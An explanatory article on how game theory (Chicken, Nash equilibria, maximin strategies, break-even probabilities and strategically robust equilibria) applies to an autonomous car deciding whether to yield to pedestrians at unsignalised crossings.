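# Autonomous vehicles and crossing pedestrians: game theory, stopping and the choice of a safe action

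## The crossing decision and the game theory behind it

The software that drives an autonomous vehicle has to decide when to let a person cross the road. Traffic lights settle this at many junctions, but at an unsignalised crossing (one without traffic lights, with or without a marked crosswalk) the car and the pedestrian have to settle it between themselves in a few seconds, mostly by watching each other move. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II*, a survey by Camara, Bellotto and colleagues (2020), cites a roadside study in which driver and pedestrian made eye contact in only 13% of encounters and signalled explicitly in 2%. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what someone else decides, offers two standard ways to choose the car's action. One gets the car through quickly if the pedestrian behaves as expected, and the other limits the damage if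 she doesn't.

A car is travelling at 30 km/h, 25 metres short of such a crossing, and a woman is standing at the kerb. The car's time to arrival, which is how long it would take to reach the crossing point at its current speed, is three seconds. If the car keeps its speed and she waits, it passes and she crosses a moment later. If it stops and she walks, the car loses several seconds. If it stops and she waits, perhaps because she doesn't trust it, neither moves, which is called gridlock. If the car keeps its speed and she walks, it may hit her.

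The planner makes the car's half of this decision, choosing the car's speed and path from sensor data and predictions. In many self-driving systems, a prediction module first forecasts where everyone near the car will be over the next few seconds, and the planner then looks for a path that keeps clear of those forecasts. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) describes this as a "pipeline" in which other people's forecast paths reach the planner as "unalterable moving obstacles". *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) notes that this arrangement keeps the design simple and lets engineers test each module separately. The arrangement works well for a pedestrian already halfway across, who will keep walking more or less whatever happens.

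The woman at the kerb is a different case, because her next move depends on the car's. Suppose the prediction module puts the chance that she steps out at 40%. She will very likely wait if the car holds its speed and very likely go if it brakes, so the 40% blends two situations and is accurate for neither. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says that common "marginal" predictors work this way, forecasting each road user independently and averaging over what all the others might do. A planner that receives the 40% brakes. The woman sees the car slowing and crosses, which makes the forecast look good even though the braking caused the crossing. Predicting first and planning second makes the car too cautious here, but it can also make a car not cautious enough. Suppose the module forecasts that she will wait because the car is coming fast. The car then slows for a speed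 bump, she takes the slowing as an invitation and steps out, and the forecast is out of date just when the planner needs it.

More accurate predictions don't necessarily improve driving. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues tested several planners that already combine prediction and planning more tightly, running them with their own predictions, with perfect predictions and with none. Perfect predictions did not make the planners drive better. In one scene, with a pedestrian crossing at an intersection, a planner called DTPP hit the pedestrian when given perfect predictions but avoided the pedestrian when using its own inaccurate ones. However, pedestrians in nuPlan, the simulator used for the test, replay their recorded movements whatever the car does, even in the mode where other cars react. The test therefore can't show whether any planner copes with a pedestrian who responds to the car.

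A cleverer predictor could forecast how the woman will respond to the car, but she is also forecasting how the car will respond to her, and her forecast may include a guess about the car's forecast. Camara and colleagues point out that these models can be nested without end, and that game theory computes the limit directly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that decision theory treats whatever lies outside one's control as "moves of nature", like the weather, while game theory treats it as the product of somebody else's reasoning. The pipeline in effect treats the pedestrian's behaviour as a move of nature.

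### The game of Chicken

In game theory, a game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. In a realistic model, a collision has a large negative payoff. Payoffs need not be comparable between players, so a payoff of 3 for the car may not be as good as a payoff of 3 for the pedestrian.

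The simplest game that fits the crossing decision is Chicken. It is named after a dare in which two drivers head straight at each other. Whoever swerves is the chicken, and if neither swerves, both may die. The payoffs below come from *Non-Cooperative Games*, a set of university lecture notes, with the car and the pedestrian in place of the two drivers. The car's payoff comes first in each cell.

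| | Pedestrian yields | Pedestrian goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Car yields** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Car goes** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest expected payoff against a given behaviour of the other. The car's best responses can be found by comparing its payoffs down each column. If the pedestrian yields, the car gets 3 by going and 2 by yielding, so it should go. If she goes, the car gets 1 by yielding and 0 by going, so it should yield. Comparing the pedestrian's payoffs along each row shows the same pattern, so she should go if the car yields and yield if it goes.

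A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. A cell in a table like this is an equilibrium if the car's payoff is its best in that column and the pedestrian's payoff is their best in that row. Two cells meet this condition, the one where the car goes and the pedestrian yields (3, 1) and the one where the car yields and the pedestrian goes (1, 3). The cell where both yield (2, 2) is not an equilibrium, since either side could get 3 by going while the other waits.

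These are pure equilibria, in which each side picks one action for certain. Chicken also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses between the actions with set probabilities. If the car goes with probability *p*, the pedestrian's expected payoff is 2 − *p* from yielding and 3 − 3*p* from going. She is willing to randomise only when the two are equal, at *p* = 1/2. The table is symmetric, so she also goes half the time, and they collide in a quarter of their encounters.

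That rate falls as the crash gets worse. If −98 replaces both zeros, *p* drops to 1/100, so a collision happens once in 10,000 encounters and both sides yield about 98% of the time. A car that meets fifty pedestrians a day would still have a collision roughly every 200 days. Although −98 is an arbitrary value, in this equilibrium a worse crash leads to fewer collisions and many more encounters in which both sides yield.

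Having several equilibria makes it hard to get advice from the theory. Each pure equilibrium is stable once both sides expect it, but they can't work out from the table which to expect. If the car acts on the equilibrium in which it goes and the pedestrian acts on the one in which she goes, both go. This is the worst outcome in the table, even though each action belongs to an equilibrium.

Right of way helps here because it changes the payoffs. If the law gives the pedestrian priority, we can model this by subtracting 2 from the car's payoffs for going. The 3 becomes 1 and the 0 becomes −2, so yielding is now better for the car whatever the pedestrian does, and the only equilibrium left is the one where she crosses. Researchers model right of way in various ways. In *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025), a simulated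 vehicle loses 30 points for failing to yield at a zebra crossing and 40 for a collision. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) instead gives the car priority and penalises the pedestrian for jaywalking, in proportion to the probability that she crosses. *Decision Making in Urban Traffic* (2025) represents each road user's right of way as a behaviour parameter between −1 and 1, which is an input to a game-based planner.

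### The security strategy

The analysis so far assumes that the pedestrian chooses sensibly. The security strategy, or maximin strategy, doesn't need that assumption. It is the strategy whose worst possible payoff is highest. In the table, the car's worst payoff is 1 if it yields and 0 if it goes, so its security strategy is to yield. Its security level, the payoff it is guaranteed whatever the pedestrian does, is 1. Randomising doesn't improve on this, because any chance of going lowers the car's payoff against a pedestrian who goes.

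Yielding secures the guarantee, but against a pedestrian who was going to wait anyway, it earns the car 2 instead of 3. If she also plays safe, both yield. Plain Chicken scores that outcome at 2 each, which suits two drivers who both swerve and drive on, but at a kerb mutual yielding is gridlock and should score lower. The lower score doesn't change the two pure equilibria. It doesn't change the security strategy either, as long as gridlock scores at least 1, which is what a player gets by yielding to someone who goes. Below 1, always yielding guarantees only the gridlock payoff, and a player can guarantee a little more by going now and then, so the security strategy becomes a mixed one. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) gives the car a third action, slowing down, which neither solution concept selects.

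In one class of games there is no such tension. A game is zero-sum when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so a single number per cell is enough. Here is an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, showing what the row player wins and the column player loses:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| **Row 2** | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| **Row 3** | 3 | 4 | 10 |

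The smallest entries in the rows are 1, 5 and 3, so the row player's security strategy is Row 2, which guarantees at least 5. The column player wants small numbers, and the largest entries in the columns are 7, 5 and 10, so Column 2 is safest. These choices give a payoff of 5, and neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so they are also a Nash equilibrium. Not every zero-sum table has such a cell, but John von Neumann proved in 1928 that when players may use mixed strategies, the highest expected payoff the row player can guarantee always equals the lowest to which the column player can limit it.

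In a zero-sum game, the action that hurts me most is the one that benefits my opponent most, so preparing for the worst is the same as preparing for a rational opponent. The encyclopedia's remark that all maximin solutions are Nash equilibria is true of zero-sum games but not of all games. In Chicken, each side's maximin choice is to yield, but both yielding is not an equilibrium.

Rufus Isaacs studied a zero-sum game related to road traffic, the "homicidal taxi driver" problem, in which he asked how a vehicle should steer to hit a pedestrian. A pedestrian facing this driver should assume the worst, because the driver is trying to hit them. Camara and colleagues explain that the taxi was a cover story for work on missile defence.

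At an ordinary crossing, by contrast, neither side wants a collision. The cell that is worst for the car is also worst for the pedestrian, and she won't step out if she has seen the car and knows it won't stop. A car that prepares for the worst case therefore prepares for something a well-informed pedestrian would not do on purpose. The equilibrium strategy relies on her being well informed, but people misjudge speeds and look at their phones, and children run after balls. The two solutions differ in how much weight they give to such cases, and the table doesn't determine the right weight.

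In *Competitive Safety Analysis*, Tennenholtz (2002) argues that Nash equilibrium is a powerful tool for describing behaviour but a weak basis for designing an agent, because the agent has no guarantee if the other players fail to do their part. He also shows that playing safe does not always mean accepting a lower payoff. In two-by-two games with no ties and no dominated actions, a player whose security strategy mixes both actions is guaranteed the same payoff it would get in a Nash equilibrium.

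That result doesn't cover Chicken, where the security strategy is a pure action, yielding. In Tennenholtz's own example with a pure security strategy, the strategy guarantees 50, while the game's only equilibrium gives 52. In Chicken, yielding guarantees the car 1, which equals its payoff in the equilibrium where the pedestrian goes first and is 2 less than its payoff in the one where the car goes first. Whether that shortfall is acceptable depends on how often the car meets pedestrians who would have waited.

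### Predicting people and controlling cars

Games have two uses in this field, which are easy to confuse. A descriptive game models how people behave, and it succeeds if they do behave that way. The solution to a control game determines the car's next action, and the game is judged by how the car fares, including when people depart from the model. A 2020 literature survey by Camara and colleagues found that descriptive games were common for road users in general and control games were rarer.

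Studies describing how pedestrians behave have since moved on to real vehicles. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026), people faced a physical self-driving vehicle under controlled conditions. Their yielding followed the S-shaped curve predicted by Sequential Chicken, a version of the game in which both sides choose slow or fast at every step of the approach.

A model that describes behaviour well can still be a poor controller. One reason, according to Camara and colleagues, is that a descriptive model may allow several equilibria without choosing among them. A researcher can simply record that both patterns occur, but the car at 25 metres has to choose an action.

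The other reason is that the car has to guess the payoffs its choice depends on. If the woman is running for a bus and going first is worth more to her than the model assumes, there may be no equilibrium in which she waits, and a car that acts as if there were one drives at someone who isn't stopping. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, lists this sensitivity to other people's assumed costs first among the practical problems of game-based planners. The models inside controllers have not always been accurate, either. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) rebuilt the model of human drivers from one of the first controllers of this type and compared it with recorded highway traffic. It picked the right manoeuvre in 40% of its predictions. The study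 covered drivers, not pedestrians, and did not measure how the errors would affect any particular controller, but 40% is low for a model that a car would use to decide who goes first.

Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues built a planner intended to work despite this weakness. It starts from a list of candidate paths for the car and each nearby road user, with the predictor's probabilities attached to the other road users' paths. For each player in turn, it holds the others fixed, raises the weight of paths that score well on progress and comfort, and lowers the weight of paths that lead to a collision or a near miss. After a set number of rounds, the weights approximate a Nash equilibrium.

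The planner continually checks whether each road user's actual movement fits the game's forecast better than the predictor's original one. If it doesn't for a given road user, the planner reduces the game's adjustments and moves back towards the cautious approach of predicting first and planning second. The planner outperformed the best existing ones by 11% on a benchmark of difficult lane changes, where the other players were cars.

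## One crossing as a table of payoffs: the Nash equilibria and the stop strategy

In Chicken, the car can only yield or go. A real car can also slow down and decide later. Lanzetti and colleagues include that option in a game between a self-driving car and a father and daughter at the side of the road. The car can maintain its speed, decelerate or stop. The family acts as a single player and can wait or cross. The car's payoff comes first in each cell.

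| | Family waits | Family crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **Car maintains speed** | 10, −1 | −50, −100 |
| **Car decelerates** | 9, −1 | −5, −10 |
| **Car stops** | 0, −1 | 0, 10 |

The car gets 10 for passing undisturbed, 9 for passing after it has slowed, and 0 for stopping. It loses 50 if it hits the family at full speed. If it has already slowed when they step out, it can still make emergency manoeuvres and loses only 5. The family loses 1 by waiting and gains 10 by crossing safely. In a collision, the family loses 100 if the car is at full speed and 10 if it has slowed. Each side chooses once, without seeing the other's choice.

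### The three equilibria

The car's best response is to maintain its speed if the family waits and to stop if they cross. The family's best response is to cross if the car stops and to wait otherwise. The game therefore has two pure equilibria: maintain and wait, with payoffs (10, −1), and stop and cross, with payoffs (0, 10). Decelerating is never the car's best response when the family's choice is certain, so it is in neither equilibrium.

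Finding the mixed equilibrium takes a little more work. If the family crosses with probability *q*, the car can expect 10 − 60*q* from maintaining its speed, 9 − 14*q* from decelerating and 0 from stopping. It will randomise only between actions that tie for best. Maintaining and decelerating tie at *q* = 1/46, but the family would rather wait than cross in front of a car that does either, so they would never cross and the tie would disappear. Decelerating and stopping tie at *q* = 9/14, or about 64%, where maintaining speed earns roughly −29. (Maintaining and stopping also tie, at 1/6, but decelerating beats both there.)

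The family will randomise only if crossing is worth −1, the same as waiting. If the car decelerates with probability *r* and otherwise stops, crossing is worth 10 − 20*r*, which equals −1 at *r* = 11/20. In the mixed equilibrium, the family crosses 64% of the time, and the car decelerates 55% of the time and stops 45% of the time.

This mixed equilibrium would be a terrible way to run a crossing, with about 35% of encounters ending in a reduced-speed collision and another 16% in gridlock. The family's crossing rate doesn't depend on the danger to the family, because it is the rate that makes the car indifferent. If the family's payoff from a reduced-speed collision were −100 rather than −10, they would still cross 64% of the time, and the car would instead stop in 90% of encounters.

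### How each equilibrium breaks

Maintain and wait gives the car the highest payoff in the table. Its weakness is that it would still be an equilibrium if the car's payoff for a full-speed collision were −50 million instead of −50. To check that neither player gains by changing alone, we compare the car's three payoffs when the family waits, and the family's two payoffs when the car maintains its speed. The car's payoff for a full-speed collision is in neither comparison.

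A family that knows the car is coming has good reason to wait, as this equilibrium requires. If the car will either stop or drive on at full speed, the family should step out only if it is more than 90% sure the car is stopping. But Lanzetti and colleagues have in mind a careless pedestrian, who doesn't respond to payoffs. If one family in twenty crosses anyway, the car's average payoff from maintaining speed falls from 10 to 7. That average combines nineteen undisturbed trips with one full-speed collision, and the standard deviation is 13.

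Stop and cross instead depends on the car stopping. Lanzetti and colleagues give the example of sensors that fail to detect the family, so that the car never stops. If this happens with probability *f*, crossing is worth 10 − 110*f* to the family. Once *f* exceeds 10%, that is less than the −1 they get from waiting. The car's payoff drops from 0 to −50*f*. This failure is a problem for any plan that involves stopping, including the security strategy, because the car has to detect someone before it can stop for them.

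The mixed equilibrium gives the car an average payoff of 0. If families cross more than 64% of the time, the car's mixed strategy gives it less than 0, falling to −2.75 if every family crosses, while stopping still gives 0. Lanzetti and colleagues conclude that stopping dominates the mixed equilibrium and that it can be discarded. Stopping does not dominate it in the textbook sense, because the mixture has a payoff of 4.95 if every family waits. Discarding it is still right, because decelerating has a higher payoff than the mixture when fewer than 64% of families cross, and stopping has a higher payoff when more than 64% do.

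There is a more general argument against the mixed equilibrium. In it the car expects 0 and the family expects −1, which each could guarantee by playing safe. Game theorists call a game "unprofitable" when equilibrium play gives the players no more than they could guarantee in this way. The crossing game isn't unprofitable, since each pure equilibrium gives one side more, but its mixed equilibrium has the same defect. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests...*, quote Robert Aumann's comment that in unprofitable games it is "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies".

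People in the laboratory seem to share some of that doubt, but many of them don't play maximin either. Morgan and Sefton (2002), in *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, studied two such games and found that neither Nash equilibrium nor maximin accounted for more than 53% of choices in either. A planner that relied on either strategy alone to predict pedestrians would therefore often be wrong, at least if people at a kerb behave like people in those experiments.

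### Stopping, waiting and gridlock

The car's worst payoff is −50 if it maintains speed, −5 if it decelerates and 0 if it stops, so stopping is its security strategy. The family's worst payoff is −1 if they wait and −100 if they cross, so their security strategy is to wait. If both follow their security strategies, the car stops, the family waits, and the payoffs are (0, −1).

Nobody gets hurt in this gridlock, but the car would gain 10 by driving on while the family waits, and the family would gain 11 by crossing while the car is stopped. As in Chicken, they can't both gain by moving. The family might well wait even if the car has decided to stop, since they need to believe it will stop before they cross. In some scenarios of a virtual-reality experiment by Camara et al. (2021), most participants did not expect the autonomous vehicle to stop.

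The table probably scores gridlock too high. The car gets 0 for stopping whether or not the family crosses, although a car that stops for someone who crosses can soon drive on, while a car in gridlock is stuck. As in Chicken, a low enough score for gridlock makes the security strategy a mixed one. If the car got −3 for gridlock, always stopping would guarantee only −3, while decelerating in 18% of encounters and stopping in the rest would guarantee about −0.9. The full stop is the car's security strategy in this game partly because Lanzetti and colleagues gave gridlock the same score as giving way.

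Even so, stopping has advantages as a baseline. Hargreaves Heap and Seven list several properties of maximin play that don't depend on how the other side reasons, including that it needs only the player's own payoffs. The car can work out that stopping is safest from the first number in each cell, without guessing the second.

Maximin also avoids the mismatch seen in Chicken, where the two players act on different equilibria and collide. It is quicker to compute in large games too, although that hardly matters in a table with six cells.

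Hargreaves Heap and Seven also prove that in some games of this size, where one player has two actions and the other has three, mutual maximin gives both players a higher payoff than any Nash equilibrium. The crossing game isn't one of them. Its mutual maximin outcome, gridlock, gives both players the same payoffs as the mixed equilibrium. Compared with each pure equilibrium, gridlock is worse for one player and no better for the other.

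The standard objection to maximin is that it is too defensive when the other player isn't an enemy. *Maximin equilibrium* (Ismail, 2014) gives an example that fits the crossing well. It takes a game where maximin guarantees the two players payoffs of 3 and 4, and adds one action for each that pays 0 to whoever chooses it and gives the other player a tiny loss. The new action's only advantage is that it can't produce a loss for the player who chooses it, yet maximin players switch to it and end up with 0, while the old equilibrium survives.

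Stopping plays a similar part in the crossing game. If the car couldn't stop, its security strategy would be to decelerate, which earns 9 if the family waits but risks −5. By stopping, the car gives up the chance of 9 to avoid the −5. Stopping every time looks wasteful if the −5 represents a hard swerve and a frightened child, but not if it includes broken bones.

Ismail's remedy is to keep the worst-case reasoning but consider only departures from which the other player would gain. At the crossing, a family that expects the car to maintain its speed would lose 99 by stepping out, so the rule excludes that possibility, and maintaining speed keeps its full value of 10. This removes the protection the car needs, because the reason for considering the worst case is that some families step out anyway.

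### Break-even probabilities

The car doesn't need an equilibrium at all if it can estimate how likely the family is to cross. It can compare its own expected payoffs directly, as in this table:

| Probability of crossing | Maintain | Decelerate | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 1% | 9.4 | 8.9 | 0 |
| 5% | 7 | 8.3 | 0 |
| 20% | −2 | 6.2 | 0 |
| 70% | −32 | −0.8 | 0 |

To see where the best action changes, write *m* for the car's payoff when it maintains speed and the family waits, *d* for its payoff when it decelerates and they wait, and −*c* for its payoff when it decelerates and they cross. Maintaining speed is worth *m* − (*m* + 50)*q*, and decelerating is worth *d* − (*d* + *c*)*q*. Decelerating is better once

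*q* > (*m* − *d*) / ((*m* − *d*) + (50 − *c*)),

and stopping, which is worth 0, beats decelerating once

*q* > *d* / (*d* + *c*).

With *m* = 10, *d* = 9 and *c* = 5, these come to 1/46, or about 2.2%, and 9/14, or about 64%. In the first formula, *m* − *d* is the payoff the car loses by slowing for a family that waits, and 50 − *c* is the payoff it gains by slowing for a family that crosses. Slowing loses 1 if the family waits and gains 45 if it crosses, so it is worthwhile once the odds of crossing are better than 1 to 45. Stopping instead of slowing loses 9 if the family waits and gains 5 if it crosses, so it is worthwhile only when the odds are better than 9 to 5.

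Decelerating is the best choice for intermediate crossing probabilities only if it keeps a larger share of the reward for getting through than of the loss from a crash. Here it keeps 90% of the reward and 10% of the loss, so it easily meets this condition. If *c* were 45 or more, it would not, and the car should switch straight from maintaining speed to stopping at a crossing probability of 1/6.

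The weakness of these payoffs is that Lanzetti and colleagues chose them to illustrate a concept and did not measure them. The penalty for a collision at speed is far too small. Suppose that decelerating delays the car by two seconds, so that one point equals two seconds of delay. The difference between passing undisturbed and hitting a father and daughter at full speed is 60 points, or two minutes of delay. With these payoffs, a car that never slowed and hit one family in seven would still score higher on average than a car that always stopped.

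We can see how much this matters by raising both crash costs and leaving everything else alone:

| Crash at full speed | Crash after slowing | Decelerate above | Stop above |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | −5 | 2.2% | 64% |
| −500 | −50 | 0.22% | 15% |
| −5,000 | −500 | 0.022% | 1.8% |
| −50,000 | −5,000 | 0.0022% | 0.18% |

In the top row, stopping is best only if nearly two-thirds of families cross. In the bottom row, it is best whenever more than about one family in 550 crosses, and for most kerbs the planner couldn't rule out a rate that high. Slides from a 2026 talk on the work by Lanzetti and colleagues call the security strategy "too robust". That is fair for the payoffs in their table, but much less so for payoffs in which a collision is rated worse than a couple of minutes' delay.

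Whether the car should stop rather than slow down depends mainly on how much harm it can still do after slowing. If the penalty for a full-speed crash becomes a hundred times larger but the penalty for a crash after slowing stays at 5, the car should start to decelerate at a crossing probability of about 0.02% but should not stop until the probability reaches 64%. The harm a slowed car can do varies with speed, distance and who is crossing, so a single number can't capture it.

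Researchers can estimate some of these quantities instead of choosing them. Camara et al. adjusted their virtual vehicle's driving style towards what participants preferred, and obtained first estimates of the parameters that a car using game theory would need. The experiment could show how people trade comfort against time, but it is a weaker guide to the payoff for a crash because nobody risks injury at a virtual crossing.

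### One simultaneous move

The break-even formulas assume the same crossing probability whatever the car does. But the family, like the woman at the kerb, can see the car, and a car that is slowing down looks much like one that is about to stop. Slowing down therefore makes people more likely to step out, although it also makes a collision less severe. If the family think the car will either stop or merely slow, crossing becomes worthwhile once they are 45% sure that it is stopping, compared with 90% if the alternative is full speed.

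If 5% of families cross in front of a car that maintains its speed, maintaining speed has an expected payoff of 7. Decelerating has a higher payoff only if fewer than one family in seven crosses when the car slows. If more of them cross, the better choice under this table is to drive on and rely on the car's speed to keep people at the kerb. That is unpleasant advice, and it depends heavily on the table's small penalties for a crash. If both crash penalties were a hundred times larger, decelerating would have the higher payoff until nearly half the families crossed in front of the slowing car.

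A stopped car avoids most of this problem, because a family that takes it for a car that stops is right. The car's payoff is 0 however many family members its behaviour persuades to cross. But the table covers only one encounter, so a payoff of 0 doesn't mean that stopping has no drawbacks.

In *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Michieli and Badia (2018) raise the concern that pedestrians and human drivers could dominate the road at the expense of cars programmed to avoid accidents. A family that has learned that the car always stops has no reason to wait, and a table for a single crossing leaves out this learning. *Strategically Robust Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) extends the approach of Lanzetti and colleagues from single moves to games played over time, in which each player can respond as the situation develops.

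The table also assumes that the car can always stop and that stopping never hurts anyone. At 30 km/h, no car can stop for a child who runs out three metres ahead. The car then can't choose the bottom row, and the safest action left is to brake as hard as possible, though it may still hit the child.

Even where the car can stop, a sudden halt may cause a rear-end collision or throw a passenger forward. If such harms reduce the car's payoff by an average of 1 per stop, stopping beats decelerating only when the crossing probability exceeds 71%, up from 64% without them. If they reduce it by more than 5, decelerating becomes the car's security strategy because it has the better worst case.

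## Planning for limited deviations: strategically robust equilibria

The car can use the break-even probabilities to choose an action if it knows how likely the family is to cross. The two standard strategies don't use such an estimate. The car either maintains its speed, assuming the family will certainly wait, or always stops, whatever the probability that they cross. Lanzetti and colleagues propose a solution between these, the strategically robust equilibrium, in which each player expects the other to roughly follow the equilibrium and prepares for the worst behaviour within a chosen distance of it.

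### The definition

In one candidate pair of strategies, the car maintains its speed and the family is certain to wait. If the robustness level ε is 0.2, the car considers every family strategy within 0.2 of that one, which here means every crossing probability from 0 to 20%. Lanzetti and colleagues call this range of strategies an ambiguity set.

The car then finds the lowest expected payoff that each of its strategies could give against any behaviour in the set. The worst case is a 20% probability that the pedestrian crosses, at which maintaining speed is worth −2, decelerating 6.2 and stopping 0. The car chooses to decelerate because that has the highest worst-case payoff. In the candidate the car maintains speed, so maintain and wait is not an equilibrium at this robustness level.

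The next candidate is that the car decelerates and the family waits. The car's calculation is the same, so it again chooses to decelerate, which now matches the candidate. The family expects the car to decelerate, but its ambiguity set includes a car that keeps full speed 20% of the time. Against that car, crossing is worth −28 and waiting −1, so the family waits. Both choices match the candidate, so decelerate and wait is a strategically robust equilibrium at ε = 0.2.

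In symbols, if *p̄* is a player's own equilibrium strategy, *q̄* is the other player's and *U* is the player's expected payoff, then *p̄* must be a strategy *p* that maximises

min { *U*(*p*, σ) : σ within distance ε of *q̄* },

and the same must hold for the other player with the roles exchanged.

Each ambiguity set is centred on the other player's equilibrium strategy, which depends on how that player guards against deviations. The calculation uses no data on real pedestrians. An engineer who planned around a measured crossing rate would be solving a different problem, with only one decision-maker.

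In return, the car gets a guarantee that, at ε = 0.2, decelerating is worth at least 6.2 on average as long as no more than 20% of families cross. The guarantee does not hold outside the set. If 80% of families crossed, decelerating would be worth −2.2, and the car would do better to stop.

### How far is one behaviour from another?

With two actions, the distance between two behaviours is the probability that has to move from one action to the other. If the car expects families to cross 5% of the time and they cross 12% of the time, the distance is 0.07, the probability that has moved from waiting to crossing.

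When players have more than two actions, Lanzetti and colleagues use the optimal transport distance. A strategy can be pictured as a set of piles of earth, one per action, with the height of each pile showing how often the player takes that action. The distance between two strategies is the least work needed to reshape one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it travels. The modeller has to choose how far apart the actions are. With two actions there is only one such distance to choose, and setting it to 1 makes the optimal transport distance equal to the probability shifted from one action to the other.

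Because the car has three actions, the choice of distances between them matters. Lanzetti and colleagues put all three at distance 1 from each other in the crossing game, so a car that slows when it should have stopped is as far from expected behaviour as one that drives through at full speed. They also describe a scheme for ordered actions, with distance 1 between neighbours and 2 between the extremes. Under that scheme, a full-speed failure would count twice as much towards ε, and the family would still trust a stopping car at a larger ε.

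The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more familiar way to compare probability distributions, would not protect the car from a family that is expected to wait but crosses. It can't compare a family that never crosses with one that crosses 1% of the time, because the second sometimes does something the first never does. A set built from it around "wait for certain" would contain no families that ever cross.

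At ε = 0, the ambiguity set contains only the expected behaviour, so each player chooses a best response to the other's actual strategy, as in a Nash equilibrium. When ε is large enough for the set to contain every possible behaviour, the expected behaviour no longer matters and each player chooses a security strategy. In the crossing game, ε = 1 is always large enough. In two-player zero-sum games, ε does not change the equilibria, because equilibrium strategies there are already security strategies.

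### The crossing game as ε rises

Lanzetti and colleagues computed the equilibria of the crossing game for ε from 0 to 1, giving both players the same level:

| Robustness level ε | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.03 | maintain and wait; stop and cross; a mixed one |
| 0.03 to 0.11 | decelerate and wait; stop and cross; a mixed one |
| 0.11 to 0.65 | decelerate and wait |
| 0.66 and above | stop and wait |

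The break-even probabilities explain the car's actions in this table. When the car expects the family to wait, its worst case is a crossing probability of ε, so it should switch to decelerating when ε reaches about 0.022 and to stopping at about 0.643. The published thresholds of 0.03 and 0.66, which come from a numerical solver, are slightly higher.

The threshold at 0.11 comes from the family. In the stop-and-cross equilibrium, the family expects the car to stop, and its worst case is that the car keeps full speed with probability ε. Crossing is then worth 10 − 110ε, which is less than the −1 from waiting once ε exceeds 0.10. With the ordered distances, the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.20.

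The mixed equilibrium shifts steadily until it disappears at the same point. At ε = 0.05, the family crosses about 59% of the time and the car decelerates about 28% of the time, so roughly 16% of encounters end in a reduced-speed collision, compared with 35% at ε = 0. Both sides do better on average than at ε = 0, but this would still be an unacceptable way to run a crossing.

Neither Nash equilibrium nor maximin selects the outcome in which the car decelerates and the family waits. Slides from a March 2026 talk by Lanzetti and colleagues call this outcome "natural", and the paper suggests that most human drivers would behave this way, though it presents no data on drivers. The payoffs support slowing. Slowing lowers the car's payoff by only 1 point if every family waits. If even one family in twenty crosses, it gives a higher average payoff than not slowing, with a standard deviation of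 about 3 instead of 13.

Gridlock returns once the car and the family each allow for a deviation of about two-thirds, with the car stopping and the family waiting. This can happen even if neither believes that the other is out to hurt it.

In some other games, robustness raises both players' payoffs, an effect that Lanzetti and colleagues call "coordination via robustification". In one of their examples, a worker may shirk and an employer may inspect. In the Nash equilibrium, the worker shirks half the time and the employer inspects half the time, and their average payoffs are 5 for the worker and −2.5 for the employer. At ε = 0.2, both rates fall to 30%, and the payoffs rise to 5.6 and −0.1. The worker shirks less because the employer allows for more shirking than expected and would otherwise inspect every time. Decelerate and wait brings no such benefit at the crossing, since the car loses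 a point compared with maintain and wait and the family gains nothing.

### Existence and computation

A planner can use a strategically robust equilibrium only if one exists in the game it faces. Lanzetti and colleagues prove that one exists for every ε whenever the standard conditions for a mixed Nash equilibrium hold. These conditions are that either each player has finitely many actions, or the action sets are closed and bounded and the payoffs vary continuously.

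The proof follows Nash's approach. It uses a map that takes a pair of strategies and returns each player's robust best responses to it. An equilibrium is a pair that is among the best responses the map returns for it. Fixed-point theorems guarantee such a pair if the map has no sudden breaks and each set of best responses is convex, which means that any mixture of two best responses is also a best response. Convexity holds because the worst case of a mixture is at least as good as the average of the worst cases of its parts. Ruling out breaks is harder because the ambiguity set moves whenever the other player's strategy changes. Lanzetti and colleagues show that optimal transport sets move continuously with their centres, so the worst-case payoff also changes continuously.

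The equilibrium can be computed without searching the infinitely many behaviours in each ambiguity set, by replacing the limit ε with a penalty. Imagine an adversary who may turn a waiting family into a crossing one but must give the car a set number of points for each unit of probability moved. The car chooses this number, the penalty, and ε times the penalty is subtracted from its payoff. If the car decelerates, its payoff is 14 points lower when the family crosses than when it waits. At a penalty of 14 the adversary gains nothing by interfering, so the car is left with 9 − 14ε, which is the value of decelerating when the crossing probability is ε.

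This change gives an ordinary game in which each player chooses action probabilities and a price, and each player's payoff is concave in their own choices. A 2023 theorem shows that finding approximate equilibria of such games is in the complexity class PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems in that class, so finding a strategically robust equilibrium is no harder in this sense. For two players, both problems reduce to linear complementarity problems, which existing solvers can handle.

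To verify a Nash equilibrium, it is enough to check that no player can do better by switching to a single action. This check is not enough for a strategically robust equilibrium, because a mixture of actions can have a better worst case than any of the actions alone. In the crossing game, for example, the security strategy became a mixture of stopping and decelerating when gridlock scored −3.

### Robust plans for moving vehicles

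A table with one choice per player leaves out movement, and the car at 25 metres can adjust its speed many times before it reaches the crossing. Research in 2026 has extended strategically robust equilibria to players that move over time, but it has not yet included pedestrians.

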